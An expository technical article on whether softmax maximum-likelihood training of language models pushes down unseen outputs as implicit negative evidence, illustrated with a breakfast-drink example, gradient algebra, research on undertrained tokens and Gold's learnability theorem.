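# Whether maximum-likelihood training treats unobserved outputs as negative evidence

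## What maximum-likelihood training does and what negative evidence means

Maximum likelihood, the standard method for training a language model, adjusts the model to make the text in a large collection of examples as probable as possible. All of the examples are positive, meaning that they show text the model should produce. But a model's probabilities must sum to one, so making the observed text more probable makes other text less probable. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as negative evidence (information that an output is wrong) against outputs that never occur in the examples. The question matters in practice because developers often fine-tune models only on examples of good answers and hope that bad answers will become less likely.

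### Predicting the next token

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model's vocabulary is the full list of its tokens. Developers usually build this list by starting from single characters, merging the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, and repeating (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026, *Large Language Models*). For English, this gives a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, in which most common words are a single token.

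At each step, the model gives a probability to every token that could follow the context, which is the text so far. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) informally defines a language model as a collection of probability distributions over the next symbol, one for each string that could precede it. The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. "Output" can therefore mean a single token or a whole sequence.

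Suppose the context "With breakfast she drank a cup of" occurs 100 times in the training data. "Tea" comes next 70 times and "coffee" 30 times, while "cocoa" and "gravel" never come next. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that these four words are the whole vocabulary.

The model first gives each possible output a logit, an unnormalised score that can be any number, positive or negative. Softmax normalisation then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

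probability of an output = exp(its logit) / (sum of exp(logit) over all outputs)

A half-trained model might have these values:

| Output | Times in the data | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 70 | 3 | 20.09 | 66.2% |
| coffee | 30 | 2 | 7.39 | 24.4% |
| cocoa | 0 | 1 | 2.72 | 9.0% |
| gravel | 0 | −2 | 0.14 | 0.4% |

Exponentials are always positive, so no finite logit gives an output a probability of exactly zero. All four exponentials are divided by the same total, so one probability can't change without changing others. If the logit of "tea" rises from 3 to 4 and the other three logits stay the same, the probability of "tea" rises to 84.2%, while those of "coffee", "cocoa" and "gravel" each fall to a little under half their previous values.

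### The loss

Each time the context occurs, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the model in the table has a loss of 0.41 on every "tea" and 1.41 on every "coffee". The average loss, 0.712, is the cross-entropy. Minimising it also maximises the likelihood of the data, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. According to *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), pretraining on general text, "midtraining" on curated text and supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations all use this objective and differ only in their data.

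The cross-entropy splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = entropy of the data + KL(data || model)

The entropy measures how unpredictable the data are in themselves. For a 70–30 split it is 0.611, and no model can get its average loss on these 100 occurrences below that, because the same context really does have two continuations. The remainder, 0.101, is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from that of the data:

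KL(data || model) = sum over outputs of data frequency × log(data frequency / model probability)

The KL divergence between the data distribution and the model's distribution is zero only when the two match. The cross-entropy is this divergence plus the entropy of the data, which training cannot change, so minimising the cross-entropy also minimises the divergence.

This version is the forward KL, an average taken over the data. "Cocoa" and "gravel" have a data frequency of zero, so they contribute no terms to it. The reverse KL, KL(model || data), averages over the model's outputs instead. The two behave differently when a model cannot match the data exactly. The forward KL is mode-covering, meaning that it favours spreading probability over everything in the data. *Surprisal-Rényi Free Energy* (2026) points out that it does so even when this puts probability where the data have little or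 none.

### Seen is not the same as supported

In these formulas, "data" can mean either the distribution of the finite training set, 70 parts "tea" to 30 parts "coffee", or the distribution of the source that generated it, which nobody observes directly. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, complains that expositions for machine-learning readers routinely write both, and the model too, with the same letter P. The training-set distribution converges to the source distribution as the sample grows, but the two differ for the samples that exist, and much of the argument about negative evidence depends on that difference.

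An output is seen if it occurs in the training data after a given context, and unseen if it does not. It is supported if the source gives it a positive probability in that context, and unsupported if the source gives it none. "Cocoa" is supported because some people drink it at breakfast, but it is unseen because it happens not to occur in these 100 sentences. "Gravel" is both unseen and unsupported. Both words have a count of zero, so the counts cannot distinguish them. A model that matched the training set perfectly would give both a probability of zero, which is right for "gravel" but wrong for "cocoa".

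A model's off-support mass is the total probability it gives to unsupported outputs. In the table, this is the 0.4% on "gravel". The 9% on "cocoa" may be too high or too low, but it is not off-support.

Usage varies in the literature. In *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, Thrampoulidis (2024) calls tokens "in-support" if they follow a context somewhere in the training set, so they are seen in the sense used here. His example is "She is excellent at her role as a", which might precede "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother" but not "run" or "and". A training set could easily lack "plumber" after those words too, and by his definition "plumber" would then be out of support, like "run".

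For ordinary text, a probability of exactly zero is also an idealisation. Aboulalaâ remarks that an ungrammatical sequence has a small but nonzero probability in the language as people write it, and no doubt someone has written a story in which a character drinks gravel. The example rests on the assumption that this source never produces such a sentence. That assumption is more natural when a fixed rule generates the data, such as a grammar or the layout of a maze.

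Valid outputs missing from the training data are a concern in fine-tuning, where a question often has many valid answers but only one reference answer. *TMS* (2026) observes that the objective gives the other valid answers no positive signal, so training can reduce the model's probability on them when capacity is limited or training runs too long.

### Explicit and implicit negative evidence

The terms "positive evidence" and "negative evidence" come from the study of how children learn language. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024), which applies them to language models, defines positive evidence as information about what is acceptable in a language and negative evidence as information about what is not. The thesis *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* defines negative evidence more narrowly, as ungrammatical sentences "marked as such". This narrower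 kind is explicit negative evidence, meaning a training example marked as something not to produce.

Plain maximum-likelihood training has no way to mark an output as bad. Even if the sentence "Nobody should drink a cup of gravel" appeared in the training data, the model would be trained to make that sentence more probable, like any other text. The model might well learn something about gravel from it, but only through learning to predict the sentence. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model generates its own answer and a scorer can mark it as bad.

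Implicit negative evidence, which linguists also call indirect negative evidence, is information against an output that a learner draws from its absence. *A Theory of Language Learning* (2021) shows why its strength is hard to judge, using the example of a child who might say "goed" for "went". If the adults around the child never say "goed" for six months, how much that counts against the form depends on how many times they would have said it had it been a word. The same work also notes that if absence counts against a form, any rare word, such as "cocoa", is at risk of being unlearned.

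Learning theorists have cared about this for decades because of a theorem that E. Mark Gold published in 1967. As *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) summarizes it, a learner cannot identify most classes of language from positive examples alone, because it cannot tell a language from a larger one that contains it. In the breakfast example, one source might allow "tea", "coffee" and "cocoa", and another might allow those three and "gravel". Every sentence from the smaller source is also possible under the larger one, so no single positive example can refute the larger one. Refuting it would take a correction or a substitute for one, and the issue is whether absence can be that substitute.

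### Three kinds of absence

Arguments about "what the model never saw" often run together situations that bear on the loss in different ways.

The simplest case is a token that never follows a context found in the data. For example, suppose "With breakfast she drank a cup of" appears 100 times and is never followed by "gravel". The loss applies directly to the model's distribution over the next token in this context, which includes the probability of "gravel".

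A whole sequence or behaviour can also be missing from the training data, such as a particular sentence, or an insulting reply in a collection of polite ones. Taken alone, the absence of one sentence means very little. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length, and as Aboulalaâ notes, any training set covers only an infinitesimal part of them, so nearly every good sentence is absent too. A missing sequence may still begin like the training data. "With breakfast she drank a cup of gravel and asked for more" matches the data as far as "of" and diverges at "gravel", which is a missing token after a familiar context. From the next word onwards, the context itself is new.

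Missing behaviours are more interesting than missing sentences, since a whole class of sequences can be absent for a reason. *Signed Rectified Flow* (2026) gives a spatial example. In a dataset of valid routes through a maze, no route passes through a wall, yet a planner fitted to those routes can still produce paths that cross walls. The paper supplies explicit negative evidence by defining the wall interiors as a negative distribution and steering the planner away from them. The planner belongs to a different family of generative models and has a different loss, so the example illustrates this kind of absence but doesn't settle how next-token training treats it.

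The overall loss is an average over contexts, weighted by how often each occurs in the training data, so a context that never occurs has a weight of zero. This is the usual case for long contexts, because a passage of several hundred words rarely occurs twice. Suppose that "On the night train the surgeon poured himself a mug of" appears nowhere in the data. The model will still give "gravel" some probability there, probably a low one, but that probability depends entirely on parameters learned from other contexts. *Decoupling Is Not Identification* (2026) notes that the spread of a softmax distribution doesn't show whether a sharp prediction was confirmed many times in training or is an extrapolation.

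### The positions

On one view, normalisation makes an output's absence from the data count against it. In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewrite the cross-entropy as a reward and find that every token other than the observed one has a reward of exactly zero. Training still suppresses these tokens "implicitly through the Softmax normalization constraint". Each time "tea" appears in the data, training lowers the logits of "cocoa" and "gravel", as negative evidence would be expected to do.

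The opposing view is that likelihood training provides only positive evidence. In an essay on why chatbots need reinforcement learning, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) wrote that supervised learning "allows only positive feedback", whereas reinforcement learning also allows negative feedback. Meng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Stability as a Liability* that the loss imposes "no direct constraints" on the model outside the outputs in the training set.

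These views are more compatible than they sound. Goldberg's own essay mentions the intuition that imitation "punishes" a model for small deviations from the prescribed text, though he did not find it a convincing argument for reinforcement learning. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes the likelihood objective as "indifferent to everything outside the training set", but in the same discussion notes that its unrestricted optimum puts all of the probability on the training samples. Both can be true. The loss has no term for "gravel", but any probability the model assigns to "gravel" is unavailable for "tea" and "coffee".

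A third group of researchers think that how strongly maximum-likelihood training treats unobserved outputs as negative evidence depends on the data, smoothing and model capacity. *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* (2026) shows how much the data alone can matter. Sixteen omissions of a form can be weak or strong evidence against it, depending on whether they all occur in one context or are spread over sixteen.

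The disagreement comes down to four points, two of which are smoothing and capacity. Smoothing is anything, deliberate or not, that keeps the probability of unseen outputs above zero. Matching the counts exactly would mean giving "gravel" zero probability, which no softmax model can do, so much depends on how close to zero the model gets. Capacity is the range of conditional distributions that a model can represent. A model with too little capacity may be unable to fit "tea" and "coffee" without also raising the probability of "gravel".

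Intuition is least reliable about generalisation. Suppression in one context may or may not carry over to similar contexts and similar outputs, and it can even have the opposite effect. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) examined sentences that linguists expected to act as indirect negative evidence against a related construction. Its results suggest that in language models these sentences may have acted as indirect positive evidence for it.

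Absence may count against unseen outputs, but to be useful as negative evidence, it must count more against an invalid output, such as "gravel", than against a valid one that the sample happened to miss, such as "cocoa". A learner that lowers the probability of both words equally has learned only that neither occurred.

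## How softmax training pushes down every output that did not occur

The best argument that maximum likelihood supplies negative evidence is its update rule, which lowers the logit of every word except the observed one. A few lines of algebra show that an explicit penalty would lower those logits by the same amount.

### The gradient on the logits

Write z_v for the logit of an output v and p_v for the probability that the model gives it. The target is the output that actually comes next in the data. Substituting the softmax formula into the loss gives

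loss = log(sum of exp(z_v) over all outputs) − z_target

Training reduces this loss by gradient descent. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each adjustable number, and every step moves that number against the slope, by the gradient times a chosen step size. For the first term, the slope with respect to z_v is exp(z_v) divided by the sum, which is p_v. The second term contributes −1 for the target and nothing for the other outputs. Together:

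gradient on z_v = p_v − 1[v = target]

The bracket equals 1 if v is the target and 0 otherwise. The gradient on the target's logit is always negative, so that logit rises. The gradient on every other logit is p_v, which is always positive, so those logits fall. *Strategies for Training Large Vocabulary Neural Language Models* (Chen, Grangier and Auli, 2015) also describes the update as increasing the score of the correct output and decreasing the scores of all the others.

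Suppose the four breakfast words start with equal logits, each with a probability of 25%. The next example is "tea", and the step size is 1. The logit of "tea" rises by 0.75 and the other three fall by 0.25, which takes "tea" to about 47.5% and each of the others to about 17.5%. One example of "tea" contains no information about which of the other words are wrong, so "coffee" falls exactly as much as "gravel", although "coffee" accounts for 30% of the data.

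The words separate only when the gradients from many examples add up. If the context occurs n times, and f_v is the fraction of those times that v comes next, then

total gradient on z_v = n × (p_v − f_v)

A seen output reaches a balance where its probability equals its frequency. The half-trained model in the previous section gave "coffee" 24.4%, below its 30% share, so the 30 examples of "coffee" pull its logit up more than the 70 examples of "tea" push it down. For an unseen output, f_v is zero, so no example in this context pulls its logit up, and the total gradient is n × p_v.

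The push is proportional to the output's current probability and depends on nothing else. Over the 100 occurrences, the half-trained model's total gradient is about 9.0 on "cocoa" and 0.4 on "gravel". Training pushes down the valid word, "cocoa", twenty times harder than the invalid word, "gravel", because the model currently gives "cocoa" twenty times the probability.

The push therefore also fades. If every example in the four-word case is "tea", each of the other words has a probability of about 2.6% after 10 steps, 0.25% after 100 and 0.025% after 1,000. Each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many steps. These figures assume plain gradient descent on logits that can move freely. Adam, the optimiser that most language model developers use or adapt, rescales the gradients and so changes the rate.

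### When a logit falls but the probability rises

A falling logit doesn't guarantee a falling probability, because the probability also depends on the other logits. Suppose the model gives "coffee" 97% and "tea", "cocoa" and "gravel" 1% each, and the next example is "tea". With a step size of 1, the logit of "coffee" falls by 0.97, while those of "cocoa" and "gravel" fall by only 0.01 each. After the step, "tea" has 6.5% and "coffee" 88.7%, but "cocoa" and "gravel" have each risen from 1% to about 2.4%.

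"Gravel" gains here because "coffee" loses so much that the total in the softmax denominator shrinks. For very small steps, the probability of a non-target output rises whenever the sum of the squares of all the probabilities exceeds the target's probability plus that output's own. This typically happens when the model puts most of its probability on some other wrong answer.

The sum-to-one constraint forces down only the combined probability of the non-target outputs, so any one of them can gain for a while. The gain is temporary if training continues on the same data and the logits can move freely, because "coffee" eventually settles at its observed frequency and the unseen words keep losing probability.

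### Comparison with an explicit penalty

An explicit penalty is the natural benchmark for this push. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced one for language models, the unlikelihood loss. For an output c that the designer has marked as unwanted, it is

unlikelihood loss = −log(1 − p_c)

The loss is near zero when c is improbable and grows as p_c approaches 1. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, derive its gradients alongside those of the cross-entropy:

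gradient on z_c = p_c

gradient on any other z_j = −p_j × p_c / (1 − p_c)

The gradient on the marked logit is p_c, the same as it gets from an example of some other word. Marking "gravel" as wrong therefore has the same effect on the logit of "gravel" as training on one more example of "cup of tea".

The rest of the vocabulary fares very differently. The table starts again from four equal logits and takes one step of size 1.

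| Output | Before | After one example of "tea" | After one penalty on "gravel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 25% | 47.5% | 26.9% |
| coffee | 25% | 17.5% | 26.9% |
| cocoa | 25% | 17.5% | 26.9% |
| gravel | 25% | 17.5% | 19.3% |

The example of "tea" lowers the probability of "gravel" more than the penalty does, because it also raises the logit of "tea" by 0.75. But the penalty takes probability only from "gravel" and shares it among the other words, including "cocoa", whereas the example of "tea" lowers the probability of "cocoa" as much as that of "gravel".

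In both papers, the choice of which outputs to penalise comes from outside the list of good examples. Welleck and colleagues wanted to reduce repetition, so at each position they penalised the words that had already appeared in the text, except the correct next word. Mu and colleagues had a model attempt mathematics problems, used an automatic checker to find the wrong solutions, and penalised those in which the model had been most confident. Both groups report that this improved their models. Likelihood training needs no such choice because it pushes down every output except the target.

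The likelihood loss pushes down unobserved outputs only in contexts that occur in the training data. In one version of Welleck and colleagues' method, the model writes its own continuation of a text and the loss penalises repetitions in it, so the penalty can act in contexts that no training document contains.

The gradient of an explicit penalty on the logits stays bounded even when the model gives the unwanted output a probability p_c close to 1. The factor p_c / (1 − p_c) grows without limit, but it multiplies the probabilities of the other outputs, which sum to only 1 − p_c. The gradients on their logits therefore always add up to −p_c, and none can exceed 1 in size. Mu and colleagues point out that the factor reaches 99 when p_c is 99%, and they recommend a very small weight for the penalty, such as 0.0001, to keep training stable. Despite the bound, the penalty can raise improbable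 outputs far faster than ordinary training would lower them.

### Zero reward or negative reward

The zero reward that Wu and colleagues find for every non-target token appears to contradict all this. They derive it from the policy gradient, a standard update rule in reinforcement learning, which averages the following over outputs that the model samples from its own distribution:

reward × gradient of the log-probability of the sampled output

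This rule is identical to cross-entropy training if the target token receives 1/p_target and every other token receives zero. On this account, the other tokens' probabilities fall only through normalisation.

The algebra is right, but it describes the same update as before. The gradient of the log-probability of the target, "tea", with respect to any other logit z_v is −p_v, so rewarding "tea" already pushes down the logit for "gravel". This push is part of the reward for "tea" if rewards are assigned to whole outputs, and a penalty on "gravel" if each logit is considered separately.

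A reward of zero has no special meaning here, because subtracting the same constant (a baseline) from every reward leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged. Under the formula of Wu and colleagues, the target's reward is 1/p_target and every other token's is 0, so the average reward is p_target × 1/p_target = 1. Subtracting that average leaves the target with 1/p_target − 1 and gives every other token −1. With four equally likely words, for example, rewards of 4 for "tea" and 0 for the rest produce the same average update as 3 for "tea" and −1 for the rest. It is therefore a matter of convention whether we describe cross-entropy as ignoring the non-targets or as punishing them all equally.

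No choice of baseline can give non-target tokens different rewards from one another. Wu and colleagues introduce such differences deliberately. In one setting, non-target tokens outside the model's 100 most probable tokens receive −0.1, and those inside the top 100 receive zero. In another, those inside receive +0.1 and those outside receive zero. Both settings use the model's current ranking to separate plausible unobserved tokens from implausible ones. If the model wrongly ranks "gravel" above "cocoa", the scheme can only reinforce the mistake.

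### Every other output as an implicit negative

The idea that likelihood training uses implicit negatives is much older than large language models. Smith and Eisner (2005), in *Contrastive Estimation*, describe training as pushing probability towards the observed examples, and argue that one should also consider where that probability comes from. Ordinary likelihood leaves the source unstated. In contrastive estimation, the designer specifies it by choosing a neighbourhood for each observed sentence, meaning the sentence itself together with a set of alternatives that serve as implicit negative evidence. For "natural language is a delicate thing", the neighbourhood might contain every version with two adjacent words swapped. Training then maximises

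total score of the observed sentence / total score of its neighbourhood

The scores are exponentials of weighted sums of features, much like the exponentials in a softmax. The model computes the sentence's score by adding up the scores of its possible grammatical analyses, which the data do not show.

If the neighbourhood contains every possible sentence, the denominator becomes the full normalising total and the objective becomes the ordinary likelihood. Smith and Eisner state this for expectation-maximisation, the standard algorithm for maximum likelihood when part of the structure is hidden. Smith's doctoral thesis (2006) likewise presents contrastive estimation as a generalisation of maximum likelihood. In next-token prediction, nothing is hidden, the neighbourhood is the whole vocabulary, and the denominator is the softmax total, so every token except the target is an implicit negative.

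The alternatives are negative evidence in a weak sense. Smith and Eisner write that they are "not treated as hard negative examples", since training merely moves probability from them to the observed sentence. Some of them may be good sentences, and the method assumes only that most are worse than the original.

Their experiments show that the choice of alternatives matters, though not in a simple way. The task was to assign parts of speech to 96,000 words of unlabelled newspaper text, given a dictionary of each word's possible tags. The scores cover only words with more than one possible tag.

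| Alternatives to the observed sentence | Ambiguous words tagged correctly |
|---|---|
| All sequences of the same length | 78.9% |
| Two adjacent words swapped | 74.7% |
| One word deleted | 59.9% |
| Ordinary likelihood (expectation-maximisation) | 60.9% |
| Random choice of tag | 35.1% |

Smith and Eisner say deletion did poorly because removing a word often does little damage to a sentence, so the alternatives aren't bad enough for the tagger to learn much from them. This supports the view that implicit negatives help only when they tend to be wrong. But the best result came from using all sequences of the same length, a set almost as indiscriminate as the one that ordinary likelihood uses. The likelihood-trained tagger also had to keep each of its internal distributions summing to one, and the contrastive taggers did not, so some of the 18-point gap may come from that difference rather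 than from the negatives.

Shortcuts for large vocabularies let us check more directly how the push works. Computing the softmax total over hundreds of thousands of words is slow, so some developers compute it over the target and a sample of other words, which Chen and colleagues call "impostors". Words outside the sample are not pushed down at that step. On the Penn Treebank, a corpus of a million words with a 10,000-word vocabulary, sampling gave a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) of 124.2, compared with 123.8 for the full softmax. Pushing down a changing sample of unobserved words worked about as well as pushing down all of them at every step.

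### Where the push leads in the long run

The discussion so far has assumed that each logit can change independently. In a real network, all the logits come from shared parameters, so a change that lowers the logit for "gravel" after one context may raise it after another. Thrampoulidis worked out conditions under which training can fit every context at once, and what gradient descent does when they hold.

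His model represents each context by an embedding, a fixed list of d numbers, and each token by a list of the same length that training can adjust. The logit of a token is the dot product of the two lists, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The training set contains m distinct contexts. The loss can reach its lower limit, the entropy of the data, only if the model reproduces the frequency of every seen token and gives every unseen token a probability of exactly zero. The loss can approach that limit under two conditions.

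Compatibility holds if some set of token vectors gives the right probability ratios between the seen tokens in every context. This requires the difference between the logits of any two seen tokens to equal the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. For "tea" and "coffee", the difference is log(70/30), or about 0.85.

Separability holds if a single set of token vectors, in every context, gives all the seen tokens the same logit and every unseen token a logit at least 1 lower.

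If we add γ times the vectors that satisfy separability to vectors that satisfy compatibility, the ratio of "tea" to "coffee" stays at 70 to 30 for any positive γ, because the separating vectors give both tokens the same logit. The logit of every unseen token falls by at least γ relative to the logits of the seen tokens.

The effect on probabilities follows from the softmax formula. Dividing top and bottom by the exponential of the unseen token's own logit gives

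probability of an unseen token = 1 / (sum over all outputs of exp(their logit − its logit))

With the separating vectors alone, each seen token contributes at least exp(γ) to the sum, so the probability is at most exp(−γ). This bound is 0.67% for γ = 5 and less than 0.005% for γ = 10. Adding the compatible vectors changes the bound only by a constant factor.

Since a softmax probability is never exactly zero, no finite weights can bring the loss all the way down to the entropy of the data, and enlarging the weights in the right direction always lowers the loss a little more. Thrampoulidis proves that if both conditions hold, gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights without limit and the loss approaches the entropy. The growing part of the weights converges to the direction that separates seen from unseen tokens by the widest margin for a given weight size, while a finite part converges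 to the values that give the seen tokens the correct probability ratios.

When the target is always "tea" in the four-word example, the gap between its logit and the others keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The gap is about 3.6 after 10 steps, 6.0 after 100 and 8.3 after 1,000.

Under these conditions, positive examples alone drive the probability of every unseen token towards zero in every training context. The theorem applies to valid tokens such as "cocoa" as well as invalid ones such as "gravel", because its conditions depend only on what occurred in the training set.

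The theorem's assumptions are strong. Thrampoulidis shows that both conditions hold if the context embeddings are linearly independent and have more entries (d) than the training set has distinct contexts (m). Real embeddings have thousands of entries, while real training sets have billions of contexts. The requirement is sufficient but not necessary, and he suggests that nonlinear networks could manage with smaller embeddings, but he leaves open the exact threshold and how Adam behaves. In practice, developers stop training after a finite time and often penalise large weights, either of which keeps the weights finite. The theorem also does not cover contexts outside the training set.

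### Networks that learn their own embeddings

The most artificial assumption is that the context embeddings are fixed, since a real network learns them. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption. They let training choose each context's embedding freely, to approximate a network flexible enough to produce any embedding. They also added a small penalty on the size of the weights and studied what happens as it shrinks to zero, which approximates very long training.

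The logits again split into a finite part, which encodes how often each seen token follows each context, and a growing part, which comes to dominate. The growing part depends only on which tokens ever follow the context, not on how often they do. This makes the first occurrence of a token unusually important. If "cocoa" appeared just once after the breakfast context, it would move to the same side of the boundary as "tea" and "coffee". Its rarity would affect only the finite part, as would any further occurrences.

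Zhao and colleagues tested the prediction on small transformers. They trained a four-layer transformer on simplified children's stories, with 104 distinct tokens and about 400 distinct contexts, until the loss was very close to the entropy of the data. The embeddings and logits it learned closely resembled the pattern they had calculated from the data alone. As predicted, contexts with the same set of possible next tokens had embeddings that pointed in nearly the same direction.

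The mathematics here requires the embedding to have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. This is a much weaker requirement than having more dimensions than there are contexts, and the test model met it with 128 dimensions for 104 tokens. Large language models generally do not meet it, because their vocabularies contain tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. They also rarely train long enough on any one text for their loss to approach the entropy of the training set.

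In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) went on to study what a model learns from this pattern of presence and absence. They use a table with a row for each token and a column for each context. Each entry is 1 if the token ever follows the context and 0 if it never does, minus the column's average. In the breakfast example, where two of four words occur, "tea" and "coffee" get +0.5, while "cocoa" and "gravel" get −0.5.

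The main patterns in this table reflect meaning. In a small artificial dataset of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is …", the strongest pattern separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. Using a simplified model of training, Zhao and Thrampoulidis also argue that networks learn the strongest patterns first. Absences in this dataset are informative. For example, no sentence describes a shark as growing roots, and sharks do not grow roots.

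With a realistic vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, of which two follow a given context, each seen token has an entry of almost exactly 1 and each unseen token has an entry of −0.00004. A single absence then counts for almost nothing, and only the combined pattern across many contexts can matter. Zhao and Thrampoulidis note that the missing pairs are partly an artefact of sampling and partly a real feature of language, but both kinds have the same value in their table.

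### Vocabulary entries that never occur

Real models provide a natural test of this mechanism. Developers often build the list of tokens from one collection of text and train the model on another, so some tokens never occur in the training data. If softmax training works as described, it should only push these tokens down, since they are never the target.

The pushes should also make the output vectors of untrained tokens with similar probabilities drift in the same direction. In the final layer, each token has an output vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the embedding of the current context. By the chain rule, the gradient on the output vector of a non-target token is p_v times the context's embedding, so each training step subtracts a small multiple of that embedding from the vector. Untrained tokens with similar probabilities undergo almost the same subtraction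 at every step.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) uses this shared direction to find untrained and barely trained tokens. It describes these tokens' output vectors as moving away from the model's mean output vector, and suggests that the common direction lets the model produce very negative logits for tokens that are never correct. The method starts with tokens that almost certainly never occurred in training, such as placeholders reserved for later use. It averages their output vectors, measures the angle between that average and every other token's output vector, and flags tokens with a small angle as possibly undertrained.

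Land and Bartolo ranked the tokens by this measure in models that use the same vectors for input and output. In other models, they ranked tokens by the length of their input vectors, which tends to stay small for tokens that never appear in the training text. They then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens, and counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% for every prompt. The confirmed tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. Among models with shared vectors, they confirmed 67 of the 999 tokens tested in GPT-2 XL, 306 of 5,012 in Command R and 3,161 of 5,117 in Gemma 2B.

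Comparing models that have the same or nearly the same vocabulary but different training data shows that the data are responsible. GPT-NeoX was trained on the same text from which its vocabulary was built, and only 10 of its 993 tested tokens were confirmed cases. OLMo, which uses almost the same vocabulary but was trained on other data, had 178. GPT-2, GPT-J and Phi-2 share a vocabulary that includes the token " SolidGoldMagikarp", but the token was a confirmed case only in GPT-J and Phi-2, whose training data are less like the text behind the vocabulary.

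OLMo's developers had recorded how often each token occurred in training, which allowed a more direct check. All the measures Land and Bartolo tried, including those based on output vectors, closely tracked these counts, from tokens that barely occurred to the most common ones. This supports the predicted drift, although Land and Bartolo call the output-vector measures heuristics that rest on a working hypothesis about training.

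The repetition test is weaker evidence for this downward push. A model may fail to repeat an untrained token because it never learned to process that token as input. A token that the model constantly receives as input but never has to predict would be a better test. Land and Bartolo found one in AI21's Jamba model. The marker that opens a text was clearly present in Jamba's training data, yet the highest probability the model ever gave it as an output was about one in a hundred million. Unfamiliarity with the token can't explain this, though the figure may not be typical because Jamba's predictions are unusually sharp in general.

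This suppression does not depend on whether a token would be a sensible output. Many of the confirmed tokens are leftover fragments, such as "\_TheNitrome", a piece of the username "TheNitromeFan" that lost its use when the full name became a token. But the confirmed tokens in Llama 2 include "Mediabestanden", an ordinary Dutch word for media files.

Tokens that never occur are also the easiest case, because every context pushes their output vectors down and none pulls them up. "Gravel", by contrast, often occurs after phrases such as "a path of" and "a truckload of". Those examples pull its output vector towards the embeddings of their contexts, and the breakfast examples push it away from theirs. How improbable "gravel" becomes after "a cup of" therefore depends on how well the network can distinguish the two kinds of context.

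## Why absence is informative when the data are a random sample

The total gradient on an unseen word's logit, n × p_v, is the number of times the word would occur, on average, if the model's probabilities were right. For the 100 breakfast sentences, the half-trained model predicts about nine occurrences of "cocoa" and fewer than one of "gravel". Neither word occurs, so the model's prediction is further off for "cocoa", and the gradient pushes that word's logit down more. Whether this larger push is justified depends on how the 100 sentences got into the data. If they are a random sample from the source, a word's absence is evidence about the source, and we can calculate how strong that evidence is.

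### Gold's theorem

Gold's learner receives a "text", an endless sequence of sentences from some language in which every sentence of the language appears at least once. Gold did not assume that the sentences are sampled at random. After each sentence, the learner guesses the language. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, state Gold's best-known result informally: if a family of languages contains every finite language and at least one infinite language, no learner can succeed on every text for every language in the family.

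For any given learner, the proof constructs a text on which that learner fails. Call the sentences of the infinite language s1, s2, s3, .... The text repeats s1 until the learner guesses the language that contains only s1. The learner must eventually do so, or it would fail on that language. The text then adds s2 and repeats both sentences until the learner guesses the language with just those two, then adds s3, and so on forever. Every sentence of the infinite language eventually appears, so this is a valid text for it, but the learner keeps returning to finite guesses and never settles.

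A learner that guesses the infinite language early has the opposite problem, because no example will contradict the guess if the true language is a finite part of the infinite one. Many cognitive scientists concluded that children must be born with constraints that keep them from overgeneralising. Johnson (2004) sets out this argument but notes that views differ on exactly what Gold's theorem shows.

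Gold's learner can infer nothing from absence because a text can present any sentence arbitrarily late. In Chater and Vitányi's example, the text may contain a billion uses of "went" before the first "goed", and the learner must still eventually accept "goed". They describe such texts as "rigged" and note that Gold himself thought requiring success on all of them might be too strict.

### What random sampling changes

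Suppose one source produces only A, another produces A and B equally often, and we see ten samples that are all A. In Gold's setting, both sources remain possible and the samples don't help distinguish them. If the samples are random, however, the A-only source produces ten A's with probability 1, while the other does so with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024.

Bayes' rule multiplies the learner's initial odds by this ratio. A learner that initially considered the A-or-B source a hundred times more likely would now favour the A-only source by about ten to one. The evidence comes from the ten occasions on which B could have occurred and did not, even though none of the ten samples is a negative example.

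Maximum likelihood compares the two sources by the same ratio. On these data, the average loss is zero for the A-only source and log 2, or about 0.69, for the A-or-B source. Minimising the cross-entropy therefore selects the A-only source, even though no label marks B as wrong.

The strength of the evidence depends on how often B should have appeared. If the wider source produces B only 10% of the time, ten A's favour the A-only source by less than 3 to 1. If it produces B 1% of the time, the ratio is only 1.1 to 1. In general, an output with probability θ stays absent from n independent samples with probability

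(1 − θ)^n

If "cocoa" had a probability of 9%, the chance that it would never occur in 100 sentences would be about 1 in 12,000. If "gravel" had a probability of 0.4%, the chance would be 67%. The sample therefore all but rules out the model's figure for "cocoa" but is consistent with its figure for "gravel". The greater push on "cocoa" is a reasonable correction to the model's estimates, even though "cocoa" is the valid word.

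Setting the formula equal to 5% gives an upper limit on the probability of anything that has not occurred:

(1 − θ)^n = 0.05, so θ ≈ 3/n

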